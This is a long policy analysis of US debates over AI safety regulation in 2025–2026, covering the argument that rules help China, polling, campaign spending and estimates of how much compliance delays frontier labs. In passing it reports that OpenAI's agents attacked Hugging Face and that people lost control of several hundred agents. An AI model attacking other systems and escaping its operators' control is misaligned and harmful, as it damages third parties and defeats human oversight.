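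After the Senate refused to override state AI laws by statute, Trump tried to do it by executive order. In November 2025 he posted that China would easily catch up unless one federal standard replaced the state laws. The following month he signed an order telling federal agencies to challenge them. The order says that the United States is in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI, and that American companies can win only if they are free of cumbersome regulation. It also makes a liberty argument against Colorado's discrimination law, which it says may force models to produce false results. Congress has not enacted any of the preemption bills that followed, so SB 53 remains in force.

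Trump was expected to sign an order on AI safety in May 2026. In response, Pethokoukis (2026), an economics writer who favours rapid growth, asked readers to imagine that a Chinese company had released the first powerful language model in late 2022, with American efforts a year or two behind. Most Americans would presumably have been alarmed. The example explains why Americans value their lead, but it assumes a gap of one or two years, far longer than any delay a disclosure law could plausibly cause.

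### The slowdown call

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published his call to pace the frontier. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported him, according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, called the fears overblown.

Trump replied on his social network that the existential threat was a "hoax" and that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). In the same post, he wrote that his administration already had tremendous "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and he singled out Amodei.

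Three days after the essay, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium on AI development would make America lose its competitive edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Bessent said that the companies should be accountable for what they build, but that staying ahead of China was important. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites Reuters for both statements. Vance said that AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them".

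Amodei had proposed slower progress, but Johnson argued against a moratorium. If companies can regulate themselves, it is hard to see why several of them shouldn't agree to slow down. Amodei had considered China too, telling CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries kept going.

Qi writes for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, and the experts in the article accuse both American camps of trying to contain China. One of these experts, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." TechRadar made a similar complaint that week, that nobody had said which model would arrive later. Anthropic has since announced short delays of its own, so Ma was at least partly wrong.

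### Trump at the United Nations

At the General Assembly on 22 September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI". Less than an hour later, Trump said that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that he also compared AI to climate change, saying that the people who had predicted death from global warming were now making the same prediction about AI. He added that he wouldn't "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution".

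The proposals before the UN were much milder than a world government. Leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, had called for binding safety measures, and France had organised a Security Council session for the next day with Altman and Amodei among the speakers. A country could join a treaty on testing models without giving the UN a police force. Trump also acknowledged some danger, saying that AI is "actually amazing, but we have to be careful" (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*).

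The historian Victor Davis Hanson made a more specific case on the same day in *AI and the Same Old Politicized Hysteria* (2026). He lists international agreements with what he calls a dismal record, from the Kellogg-Briand Pact, which outlawed war in 1928, to the Paris climate accord. He is arguing that treaties are too weak, while the liberty objection is that they would be too strong. A critic can worry about both, but the failures Hanson lists support the first worry and, if anything, weaken the second.

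China had also declined to support binding rules. When President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) calls the result apparently paradoxical. Trump had said that restraint would benefit only China, yet China rejected restraint too. The two governments still agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. On 20 November, after meeting Xi again, Trump said they had agreed to do "some joint guardrails", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). China's record of the meeting adds little detail, so it isn't clear what these guardrails will be.

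| Proposal | What it involves | How the objections came up | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking up Facebook, 2018 onwards | Splitting or restraining big technology companies | Zuckerberg and Sandberg: Chinese companies would gain | Congress passed no such law |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Safety plans, audits, ability to shut models down | Andreessen Horowitz: China is catching up. OpenAI: regulate federally | Newsom vetoed it for other stated reasons |
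| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | States stop enforcing AI laws | Supporters cited the race; opponents cited states' rights | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Disclosure and incident reports | OpenAI: consistent federal rules keep the edge over China | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025–26 | Disclosure and incident reports | Leading the Future: such laws help China win | Softened; starts January 2027 |
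| Executive order, December 2025 | Federal agencies challenge state AI laws | Trump cited the race, and Colorado's law as a threat to truthful AI | State safety laws still stand |
| Data centre moratorium bill, March 2026 | A halt to AI data centres | Newspaper commentators: a "gift to Beijing" | Not passed |
| Sanders-Casar bill, September 2026 | Ban on superintelligence, pause on advanced AI | Johnson, on any moratorium: America would lose its edge | Not passed |
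| Slowdown call, September 2026 | Companies slow down together | Trump: a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" | No law; Anthropic has begun short delays |
| Binding rules at the UN, September 2026 | International safety measures | Trump: a "globalist scheme" | US and China abstained, then agreed to talks |

### Do stricter rules meet stronger objections?

The warnings about China hardly change with the strictness of the rule. OpenAI worried about America's "edge over the PRC" when California was considering a disclosure law, which might delay a company by a few days of paperwork. Johnson worried about the "competitive edge" when discussing a halt to all development, which might delay a company by years.

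Critics differ in the alternatives they propose. The opponents of SB 1047 and SB 53 mostly wanted the federal government to regulate instead, and some of them backed actual bills in Congress. Johnson proposed self-regulation, and Trump proposed relying on a president with a high IQ. The objections also become less detailed as the proposals get bigger. Andreessen Horowitz could list the clauses of SB 1047 that would hurt a start-up, while the replies to the slowdown call were about winning and losing in general. This is partly because a bill, unlike an essay, has clauses to criticise. Still, OpenAI's 2024 letter warned of a danger to the American lead without estimating the delay, which readers would need to know to judge the danger.

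Critics have two decent reasons to object to a mild rule almost as firmly as to a harsh one. They may expect the rule to grow, as Amodei's own demands have. They may also worry about the total burden, since complying with fifty incompatible state disclosure laws could be expensive even though complying with one is cheap. So far New York has largely copied California, which keeps the extra cost low. If later states write different rules, the complaint about a patchwork will get stronger.

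Only the milder rules became law, but that doesn't mean the race objection stopped the others. Newsom gave different reasons for his veto, and Congress rarely passes ambitious technology bills of any kind.

### The same test applied to chips

Someone who thinks it would be disastrous for America to lose a little of its lead should be at least as worried about selling China the chips it needs to catch up. Some people are clearly consistent on this. According to Rosen (2026) in *Our AI Race with China*, Dmitri Alperovitch, who runs a security policy think tank, called at a House hearing in April 2026 for rigorous enforcement of the ban on selling advanced AI chips to China so that America doesn't "arm the enemy". Amodei also supports tighter controls.

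Trump's argument that state AI laws would hold America back in the race with China conflicts with his policy on chip exports. On 8 December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. Three days later he signed the order against state AI laws, citing the race. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has been similarly inconsistent. In November 2025 he said that China was going to win the AI race, partly because of the prospect of fifty sets of state rules, while he was lobbying to sell more chips there.

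Both men reply that Chinese companies that buy American chips will keep depending on American technology and won't give their money to Huawei, China's main chip designer. If winning means getting the world to build on American products, it can make sense to both sell chips and oppose state rules. But the reply conflicts with the belief that whoever first builds self-improving AI will win for good, because then the chips' computing power would matter far more than the sales.

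The administration has itself also slowed down an American company. Roytburg reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a rare designation, and that the administration stalled the release of Anthropic's Mythos model. Officials may have had good reasons, but a government that holds back one of its country's most capable models can't consistently say that every delay helps China.

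This should also bother people who make the liberty objection. Officials did it without a new safety law, so there were none of the published criteria or protections against favouritism that Amodei's proposal would include. When a president reminds a critic by name that he has criminal power over the critic's industry, he is already doing some of what libertarians expect a future regulator to do.

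### Companies and their interests

OpenAI's position has changed several times. In 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models. The next year OpenAI opposed SB 1047 because it wanted federal rules, and in 2025 Altman told Cruz that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. In September 2026 he backed a slowdown and went to the UN to talk about cooperation. Throughout, OpenAI has preferred national or international rules to state ones, which would also suit a large company that sells everywhere.

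The latest change came two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. People who had just lost control of several hundred agents may have become more worried about losing control, which is at least as likely as the cynical explanation that the company needed to look responsible. OpenAI would make much the same statements in either case, so the better evidence will be whether it supports a binding law that burdens the company.

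Other positions match commercial interests more closely. Nvidia sells more chips when everyone builds faster. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups and open models, which it said SB 1047 would hurt. Ma's theory is that companies are calling for a slowdown because their lead is shrinking and they want everyone else to stop. The Heritage Foundation's *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, however, finds it ironic that several AI companies are the chief advocates of heavier regulation. The conservative think tank fears that a bureaucratic "safety" mindset could put trillions of dollars of investment at risk.

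Musk's position is harder to explain by financial interest. He supported SB 1047 in 2024 although it would have applied to his own company, xAI. But he was also feuding with OpenAI at the time, which may have influenced him. A company with a financial reason to warn about China can still be right, though its interest is a good reason to ask for the numbers behind the warning.

### The charge that safety advocates serve China

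Some critics go further and say that the safety movement itself is helping Beijing. The columnist Daniel Greenfield made the charge at length on 1 October 2026. Greenfield (2026), in *AI and the Anti-AI Movement are Threats*, offers evidence of several kinds:

- Senator Sanders held an event on AI safety at the Capitol with Chinese professors who had worked on China's AI governance. The Washington Times identifies two speakers as Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance.
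- The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group involved in that event, had advertised a PhD fellowship on governing AI jointly with China.
- Xiaohu Zhu, who founded a Chinese centre for AI safety, endorsed a statement by the institute. He also belongs to the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, named after an American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy.
- The coalition wants a treaty between China and the United States, followed by a global body with "exclusive control over all potentially dangerous AI research".

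The first three points show contact between American campaigners and Chinese academics, but not that anyone in Beijing directs or pays the campaigners. People who want a treaty with China have to talk to Chinese experts, just as American arms controllers talked to Soviet physicists, so campaigners acting independently of Beijing would have the same contacts.

The fourth point is much better, although it supports the liberty objection more than the charge about China. The coalition says that its new body could be "extensible" to climate, nuclear weapons and "our digital public sphere", which Greenfield reasonably reads as a possible route to global control of speech. At least one group on the safety side, then, does want something close to what Thiel fears. But it is a small group based in Rome, and Greenfield gives no sign that the people who wrote SB 53 or RAISE share its plans. He also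 accepts some regulation, since he thinks that actual dangers from AI "can be regulated the way we regulate all other products".

Others had made the charge earlier in the year, mostly about data centres. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in March to halt their construction, in order to "give democracy a chance to catch up". The Washington Examiner's *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work* called the movement behind such moratoriums "a foreign-policy gift to Beijing". In May the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) named three channels of influence: Chinese state media, a network around the China-based American businessman Neville Singham, and money from foreign billionaires. Senator Tom Cotton then asked the Justice Department to investigate, and Representative Brett Guthrie asked the FBI for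 information, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Notorious China-Based American Mogul Is Running Shadowy Influence Campaign*.

Chinese influence operations do exist. OpenAI reported in June that people in China had used its models to try to sway American debates about AI. *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (Rosen, 2026) treats this as proof of Beijing's meddling. In August the social network X said it had identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. About 200 of them, or one in a thousand, were posting about American AI and energy policy, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). That is too few accounts to support the article's headline.

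There is less evidence that China pays the opponents. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* describes rich investors who say local activists are part of a Chinese campaign but can't link them to China. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reports that industry groups that made similar claims admitted they couldn't say exactly how many of the posts came from China. Elena Schlossberg, who campaigns against data centres in Virginia, told Axios she knows the opposition is organic because people all over the country ask her for help.

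These operations also target a different argument, since someone who objects to a data centre may be worried about electricity bills and have no view on whether AI could escape human control. Nonzero's *AI and the New McCarthyism* quotes a New York Post column that puts socialists, Hollywood unions, January 6 organisers and Chinese officials in a single alliance to slow American AI. The Nonzero title compares this to the 1950s, when sharing a goal with communists could be enough to make someone a suspect.

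Beijing's public statements also give some reason to doubt the charge. When American executives proposed a slowdown, China's foreign ministry called it fearmongering, and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". A government that badly wanted America to slow down might have welcomed the idea. But Amodei's proposal came with tighter chip controls, which China had good reason to reject. Beijing could also want America to slow down alone, in which case a one-sided pause would be useful to it, whatever the motives of the Americans who asked for it.

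## Whether the objections persuade voters

Phillips quotes Senator Ted Cruz putting the race objection memorably: "I'd rather they be American killer robots and not Chinese killer robots." Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but most also want safety rules. When pollsters make them choose, they usually choose the rules, even when the question mentions China.

### Rules or speed

Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technology and national security, asked about rules and speed without naming China, as Vigers and Lall describe in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. Fox News named China as the reason for speed in a poll reported in Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025). The polling firm Change Research asked about losing the lead to China, according to Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means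 Falling Behind China)*. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) has the largest set of questions.

| Pollster | Date and sample | The choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup (Vigers and Lall) | April–May 2025, US adults | Maintain safety and data-security rules at the price of developing AI "more slowly", or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% rules, 9% speed |
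| Fox News (Balara) | 12–15 December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | A careful approach to manage risks to the US, or rapid progress "to stay ahead of countries like China" | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Change Research (Swartz) | 3–7 April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Whether to have stricter rules even if China might take the lead | A majority for stricter rules |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety and security standards, or no regulation | 78% standards, 8% no regulation |

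Gallup and Fox got almost the same results, but their questions differed in more than the mention of China. Gallup asked about maintaining rules, which is easier to support than adding new ones. Its question also covered data security, so someone worried about leaked medical records could choose the rules without having any opinion on frontier models. In that survey, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans chose the rules. Fox offered a careful approach, which a company could take without any law. Change Research came closest to testing the race objection, because its question mentioned that rules might make America lose its lead. Even then, more Republicans wanted stricter rules than opposed them.

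Voters' support for an AI policy can depend more on the alternative offered than on the policy itself. The AI Policy Institute found that respondents preferred a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Across eight wordings, support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78%. The top figure probably overstates support, because the no-regulation option, as the institute describes it, made users responsible for anything illegal and gave no warning about China, which many opponents of regulation would mention first. The respondents also came from opt-in online panels, not a random sample.

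Some polls come from groups with a stake in the results. Jones's *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (2026) reports a poll commissioned by a coalition of artists and writers whose work AI threatens. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) accuses the polling firm Blue Rose Research of using leading questions and false choices to find messages that help Democrats. But Gallup and Fox News, which have no obvious reason to favour AI safety rules, also found large majorities for caution.

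How important people say American leadership in AI is also varies with how the question is asked. In spring 2025 RAND asked 2,000 adults to rate its importance from 0 to 10, and 72% gave it at least a 6. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) concluded that the public broadly shared the White House's view of a race for dominance. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults that offered answers in words instead of numbers, and 43% called American leadership extremely or very important. The figure was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats, so the race objection has a more receptive audience on the right.

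Pew also found that 36% of adults think China is ahead in developing AI, while 12% think the United States is. Politicians who warn that the United States could lose its lead are therefore speaking to many people who think China is already ahead.

### Where "eight in ten" comes from

The claim that about eight in ten Americans support more AI regulation circulated during the arguments of September 2026. ChinaTechNews' *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) repeats the figure from an analysis of Trump's position and adds that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans agree, but it doesn't name a pollster.

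The most likely source is Gallup's 80%, which included majorities in all three groups. If so, the figure was more than a year old, and the wording had changed from "maintain rules" to "more regulation." The other possible sources don't fit much better. In Fox's poll, eight in ten wanted a careful approach, and in the AI Policy Institute's, 78% preferred standards to no regulation. The figure is reasonable shorthand for a widespread preference for caution, but it doesn't measure support for any bill.

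### Whether a warning about China changes minds

These polls can't show how persuasive the race objection is, because people who favour speed may have done so before they heard it. A randomised experiment could measure this by giving a warning about China to some participants, chosen at random, and comparing their support for safety rules with the other participants' support. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on either objection, so the evidence has to come from related studies.

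America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked the same people about AI policy before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. The share who preferred policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33%, while 50% still wanted limits. A 14-point shift is large for one message, but the poll had no control group, and people who are asked the same question again after a warning may guess which answer the pollster wants. They also heard no reply to the warning, which they would hear in a real campaign.

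An older randomised experiment found much smaller changes in opinion. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* tested several messages about an AI arms race, including a nationalist call to stay ahead of China. Most did little to change people's preferences. The exception was a warning about the dangers of an arms race, which led to 27% less agreement that America should invest more in military AI. But the questions were about military spending and cooperation with China, and the experiment predates ChatGPT by years.

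Rivalry between the US and China may also affect how much privacy people will give up. *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* reports a randomised experiment in which reminders of the AI competition, or of American sanctions, made Chinese internet users more willing to share their data with private companies. If Americans react similarly, talk of a race could weaken their support for privacy protections, but a Chinese sample can't show whether they do.

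The research firm Engagious watched conservatives and liberals react to scripts in focus groups in July and August 2026, while developing messages in favour of safety rules. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if America regulated itself, and that most of them supported a binding international agreement. Their worry about China led them towards the kind of treaty that the liberty objection warns against most strongly, which is awkward for anyone who makes both objections.

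Warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei didn't convince the conservatives in the first round. In the second, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face, which worked much better. The firm also changed other parts of the script, and the focus groups were too small to measure the effect reliably.

### Distrust of government

Pollsters have tested the liberty objection even less. In the polls in the table, respondents weighed safety rules against speed, the race with China or no regulation, but never against surveillance or government power.

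Widespread distrust could make voters receptive to the liberty objection. Balara reports that voters split over who should oversee AI, with 28% choosing the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. But only about one in ten said that nobody should regulate it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that neither ideology nor trust in government predicted support for regulation. If the liberty objection were driving opinion, people who distrust their government should have supported regulation less. Results pooled across countries could hide a stronger link in America.

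The conservatives in the focus groups distrusted bureaucracy and accepted regulation grudgingly. They preferred specific measures, such as incident reports and a kill switch, to the general idea of "more regulation". Critics may therefore persuade more voters by attacking regulation in general than by attacking a particular disclosure law.

Liberty can also be an argument against AI companies. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a group that opposes preemption. They showed people quotations from public figures without naming the speakers. Sacks's call to "do everything we can to help our companies win" and remove red tape drew 35% agreement and 21% disagreement. Senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI is working against the working man's "liberty and his worth" drew 44% agreement.

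### What the campaign groups advertised

The industry has put a lot of money behind the race objection. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. In its mission statement, quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), the network promises to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". According to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also among the largest donors.

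The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit, on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

Voters often couldn't have guessed that these groups' advertisements had anything to do with AI. ArcaMax quotes one that promised Utah Republicans that "Celeste Maloy will never let you down" and another that praised an Oregon Democrat for "standing up to big pharma". The Texas Tribune (2026) found advertisements in Texas that didn't mention AI either.

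The China argument appeared mostly in advertising about policy. In May 2025 the American Edge Project, a technology advocacy group, ran a television advertisement saying that China's vision for AI was "driven by censorship, oppression, and control", according to Axios (2025). Late that year Building America's Future, a group funded by Musk and others, told viewers that "America is losing the AI race to China and liberal states are to blame". The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Pro-Trump Group Wades Into GOP Battle Over AI Regulation* describes the advertisement as part of a campaign for preemption. Build American AI, Leading the Future's sister organisation, offered influencers deals through a marketing agency, such as $5,000 per TikTok video, to present China's rise as a threat, according to Obsolete.

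None of these advertisements warned that safety rules lead to tyranny. American Edge cited freedom as a reason to beat China. The contrast with the candidate advertisements suggests that campaign professionals thought the race objection was better for persuading Congress than for winning seats, though they may just have wanted to hide who was paying.

### Alex Bores and the midterms

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. An early advertisement against him warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". On 23 June 2026 he lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher.

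The spending figures make it hard to credit the industry with Bores's defeat. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, but Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, puts the total from groups on his side at $19 million. Bores's allies therefore spent about twice as much as his opponents and still lost. Lasher was already the favourite, and he had $10 million of help from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. He also promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores, so voters who wanted regulation could choose either man.

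By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, and Bores was the only Public First candidate to lose, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. A network can easily get a high win rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs, for example, won all 74 races in which their candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

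AI groups largely stayed out of the close contests in November. Sledge calculated a few days before the vote that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest exception was South Carolina, where super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

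Democrats took control of Congress on 3 November. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but most Republicans in close races lost regardless of which network had backed them. A national swing against the president's party explains those losses better than voters' views about AI safety do.

Where AI did affect the vote, the issue was mostly data centres. Voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day, according to Stan. But people can vote against a data centre over electricity bills alone. Even in June, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues by importance to voters, Rogelberg reported. In an election, voters make one choice covering all of these issues, between candidates who also differ in party, money and talent.

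In an experiment, Toscano and Stone told each respondent about one position held by a Democratic or Republican candidate, chosen at random, and asked whether it made them more or less likely to vote for that person. Support for making AI companies liable for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Republican-leaning voters nationally were roughly neutral towards candidates who wanted to limit state AI laws, but those in Michigan and Louisiana were less likely to vote for them. The experiment didn't test the arguments for these positions. A candidate who defended limiting state laws by warning about China might do better, or might do worse by reminding voters that they like those laws.

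## How much safety rules slow the companies they bind

Campaigners who warn voters about China seldom estimate how long a safety rule would delay American firms. Guesses about this delay, which is a term in the lead formula, range from a few hours to several years. People who guess low tend to count the time spent on testing, while those who guess high are thinking of everything else a company has to do once a law applies to it.

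### The 1% estimate

The best-known low estimate comes from Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten and covers laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The most expensive requirement in these laws is testing whether a model can hack critical infrastructure or help someone build a biological weapon. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already run similar tests on public models, and Alexander puts their yearly budgets at about $5 million and $15 million respectively. Because companies pay higher salaries, he estimates $25 million for a company's testing. He expects GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would be at most a thousandth of that.

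He then asked some people who work at AI companies, who told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested an overall figure of 1% of training costs. He guesses that outside audits and a way of tracking where chips are, if safety campaigners later won them, would add another 1%.

An older comparison gives almost the same fraction. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, estimated that a high-quality set of tests would cost about $235,000. That was 0.12% of the estimated $191 million it cost to train Google's Gemini, and 0.3% of the $78 million for GPT-4. Alexander's estimate for testing is about a hundred times larger, but so is the cost of the training run he compares it with. Both writers favour safety rules, and neither figure is a record of what a company spent.

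### Converting money into time

The race objection is about months, so the percentages need converting. A company that has to pay 2% more for the same model can train a slightly smaller one instead. It then runs behind schedule by however long its training runs take to grow by 2%:

**delay in years = ln(1 + *c*) ÷ ln(*g*)**

Here *c* is the extra cost as a fraction of the cost of training, *g* is how many times larger training runs become each year, and ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute has grown 5 times a year since 2020. Spending on training grows more slowly, at 3.5 times a year, because chips get cheaper. Using the slower rate gives a more cautious estimate.

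| Extra cost | What it might represent | Delay at 5× a year | Delay at 3.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Alexander's testing bill alone | 5 hours | 7 hours |
| 1% | His full estimate for disclosure laws | 2.3 days | 2.9 days |
| 2% | The same, plus audits and chip tracking | 4.5 days | 5.8 days |
| 10% | His estimate for disclosure laws, if it is ten times too low | 22 days | 28 days |
| 20% | An extra fifth spent on monitoring | 41 days | 53 days |
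| 100% | Ten rules that cost 10% each | 157 days | 202 days |

The delay depends little on how fast training compute grows. Epoch AI gives a range of 4 to 6 times a year, which puts the delay from a 2% cost between 4.0 and 5.2 days. Growth may also slow soon. Part of it comes from longer training runs, whose length has grown by about 1.4 times a year. Epoch AI expects this to stop around 2027, because runs of more than about nine months aren't worth it. If runs stop getting longer, compute would grow about 3.6 times a year and the delay would be just under six days.

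The price of a training run matters more, and Alexander's $25 billion may be too high. If Gemini's $191 million had grown 3.5 times a year for three years, a frontier run in late 2026 would cost about $8 billion. His $250 million for disclosure laws would then be 3% of the cost, or a delay of about a week. Wilson cited a forecast of only $1 billion by 2027, which would make the $250 million a quarter of the cost and the delay seven weeks. Much of the $250 million would presumably shrink along with the training run, so seven weeks is probably too long, but Alexander's figure of 1% is much less certain than it looks.

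Alexander concedes that his estimate could be off by a factor of ten, and that there could be ten such rules. If both were true, the rules would together double the cost of training and set a company back by about five months. Bessent puts the whole American lead at three to six months. So it is reasonable to worry about rules accumulating, even if each one is cheap.

The formula assumes that money is what holds a company back. More money buys more chips, but it doesn't shorten the wait for a lawyer's reply.

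### Friction inside the company

Rohit Krishnan, replying in Strange Loop Canon, agrees with most of Alexander's argument but thinks the 1% figure leaves out how much safety evaluators slow everyone else down. Evaluators need things from engineers, engineers wait for approvals, and the company runs fewer experiments in a month. Krishnan thinks the speed of iteration matters a great deal, especially if AI is starting to improve itself.

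His example is Facebook's legal department. It has about 2,000 people out of 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, and has doubled since before the pandemic. Its lawyers probably don't cost much more than other staff, but Krishnan believes they slow the business by far more than 2.5%. He adds two other sources of delay:

- **Hiring.** AI companies compete for brilliant 22-year-olds, who may not want a job with more compliance in it.
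- **Legal caution.** Many proposed duties are vague. Nobody has a settled way to measure bias, or to separate the danger a model adds from its general ability, so staff can't be sure what the law allows.

Krishnan also expects rules to accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the September 11 attacks. He writes that Alexander's "entire calculation flips" if these indirect costs dominate the direct ones.

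The mechanism is plausible, but Krishnan gives no figure for how much Facebook's lawyers slow it down, and a social network's legal department does plenty of work unrelated to product safety. He also accepts that the lawyers may prevent enough trouble to be worth the strain. The point about hiring is weaker. One commenter on the post, who knows many strong researchers, replied that nearly all of them want to build powerful AI with some care, and that many have ended up at Anthropic.

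Krishnan mentions that the major companies already spend enormous sums on testing and monitoring their models. This supports Alexander's argument more than Krishnan's, because a law that requires what a company already does adds little to what slows it down.

Friction could still matter more than fees because the delay it causes accumulates. A company that always pays 2% extra stays about five days behind where it would have been. If a rule slows all its research by 2%, it loses another seven days every year. At 5%, it loses 18 days a year and is three months behind after five years. Nobody has published a measurement of this slowdown for a frontier company, so neither Alexander nor Krishnan has the figure their disagreement depends on.

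Krishnan worries that safety rules could turn the United States into "the Brussels of AI", but says most current ones don't seem to have that effect yet. He approves of whistleblower protections and of testing before release, and wants people to argue about particular rules rather than safety regulation in general.

### What broader laws have cost

If Krishnan is right, companies should find that regulation costs far more than they budgeted for. Fortune's opinion piece *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) describes one company that did, a start-up called PerceptIn that set aside $10,000 for compliance. Compliance ended up costing more than $344,000 for each project it deployed, over twice what it spent on research and development, and the company has since closed.

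That is an underestimate by a factor of more than 34. If Alexander had underestimated his $25 million testing bill by the same factor, the real cost would be about $860 million, or 3.4% of a $25 billion training run, and the delay would be about eight days. OpenAI could survive that, even though an error of the same proportion can ruin a start-up.

The rules in the article also differ in kind from SB 53. The article's main example is a hiring tool that has to meet California's record-keeping and anti-bias rules, Colorado's requirement for impact assessments and New York City's requirement for bias audits, each with its own definitions. SB 53 doesn't cover hiring tools, and its heaviest duties don't apply to start-ups like PerceptIn.

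The comparison with GDPR, the EU's 2018 privacy law, has the same problem. Critics often cite the law as a warning, and the Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* says that multiple studies associate it with fewer new apps and a more concentrated market. One would expect both effects from a law that requires similar paperwork from a two-person app maker and from Google. They are good reasons to exempt small companies from AI rules, but they don't show that a large company released its products later, and the race objection depends on that kind of delay.

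Official estimates don't help much either. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, cites figures from the EU and the UK, and newer American ones for changes to California's privacy law and for rules under President Biden's order on AI. He concludes that compliance could cost billions of dollars across the economy. But thousands of businesses would share that cost, and most of them will never train a frontier model. The European Commission's estimate covers the AI Act as first proposed in 2021, before lawmakers added the duties for general-purpose models, so it leaves out the part of the Act that matters most for the race with China.

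### SB 53 in practice

SB 53 should provide better evidence, since it binds the right companies and has been in force since January 2026. But no company seems to have published how much compliance costs or how much time it takes. Outsiders would also struggle to check such a figure. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic used its right to redact confidential information to remove most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

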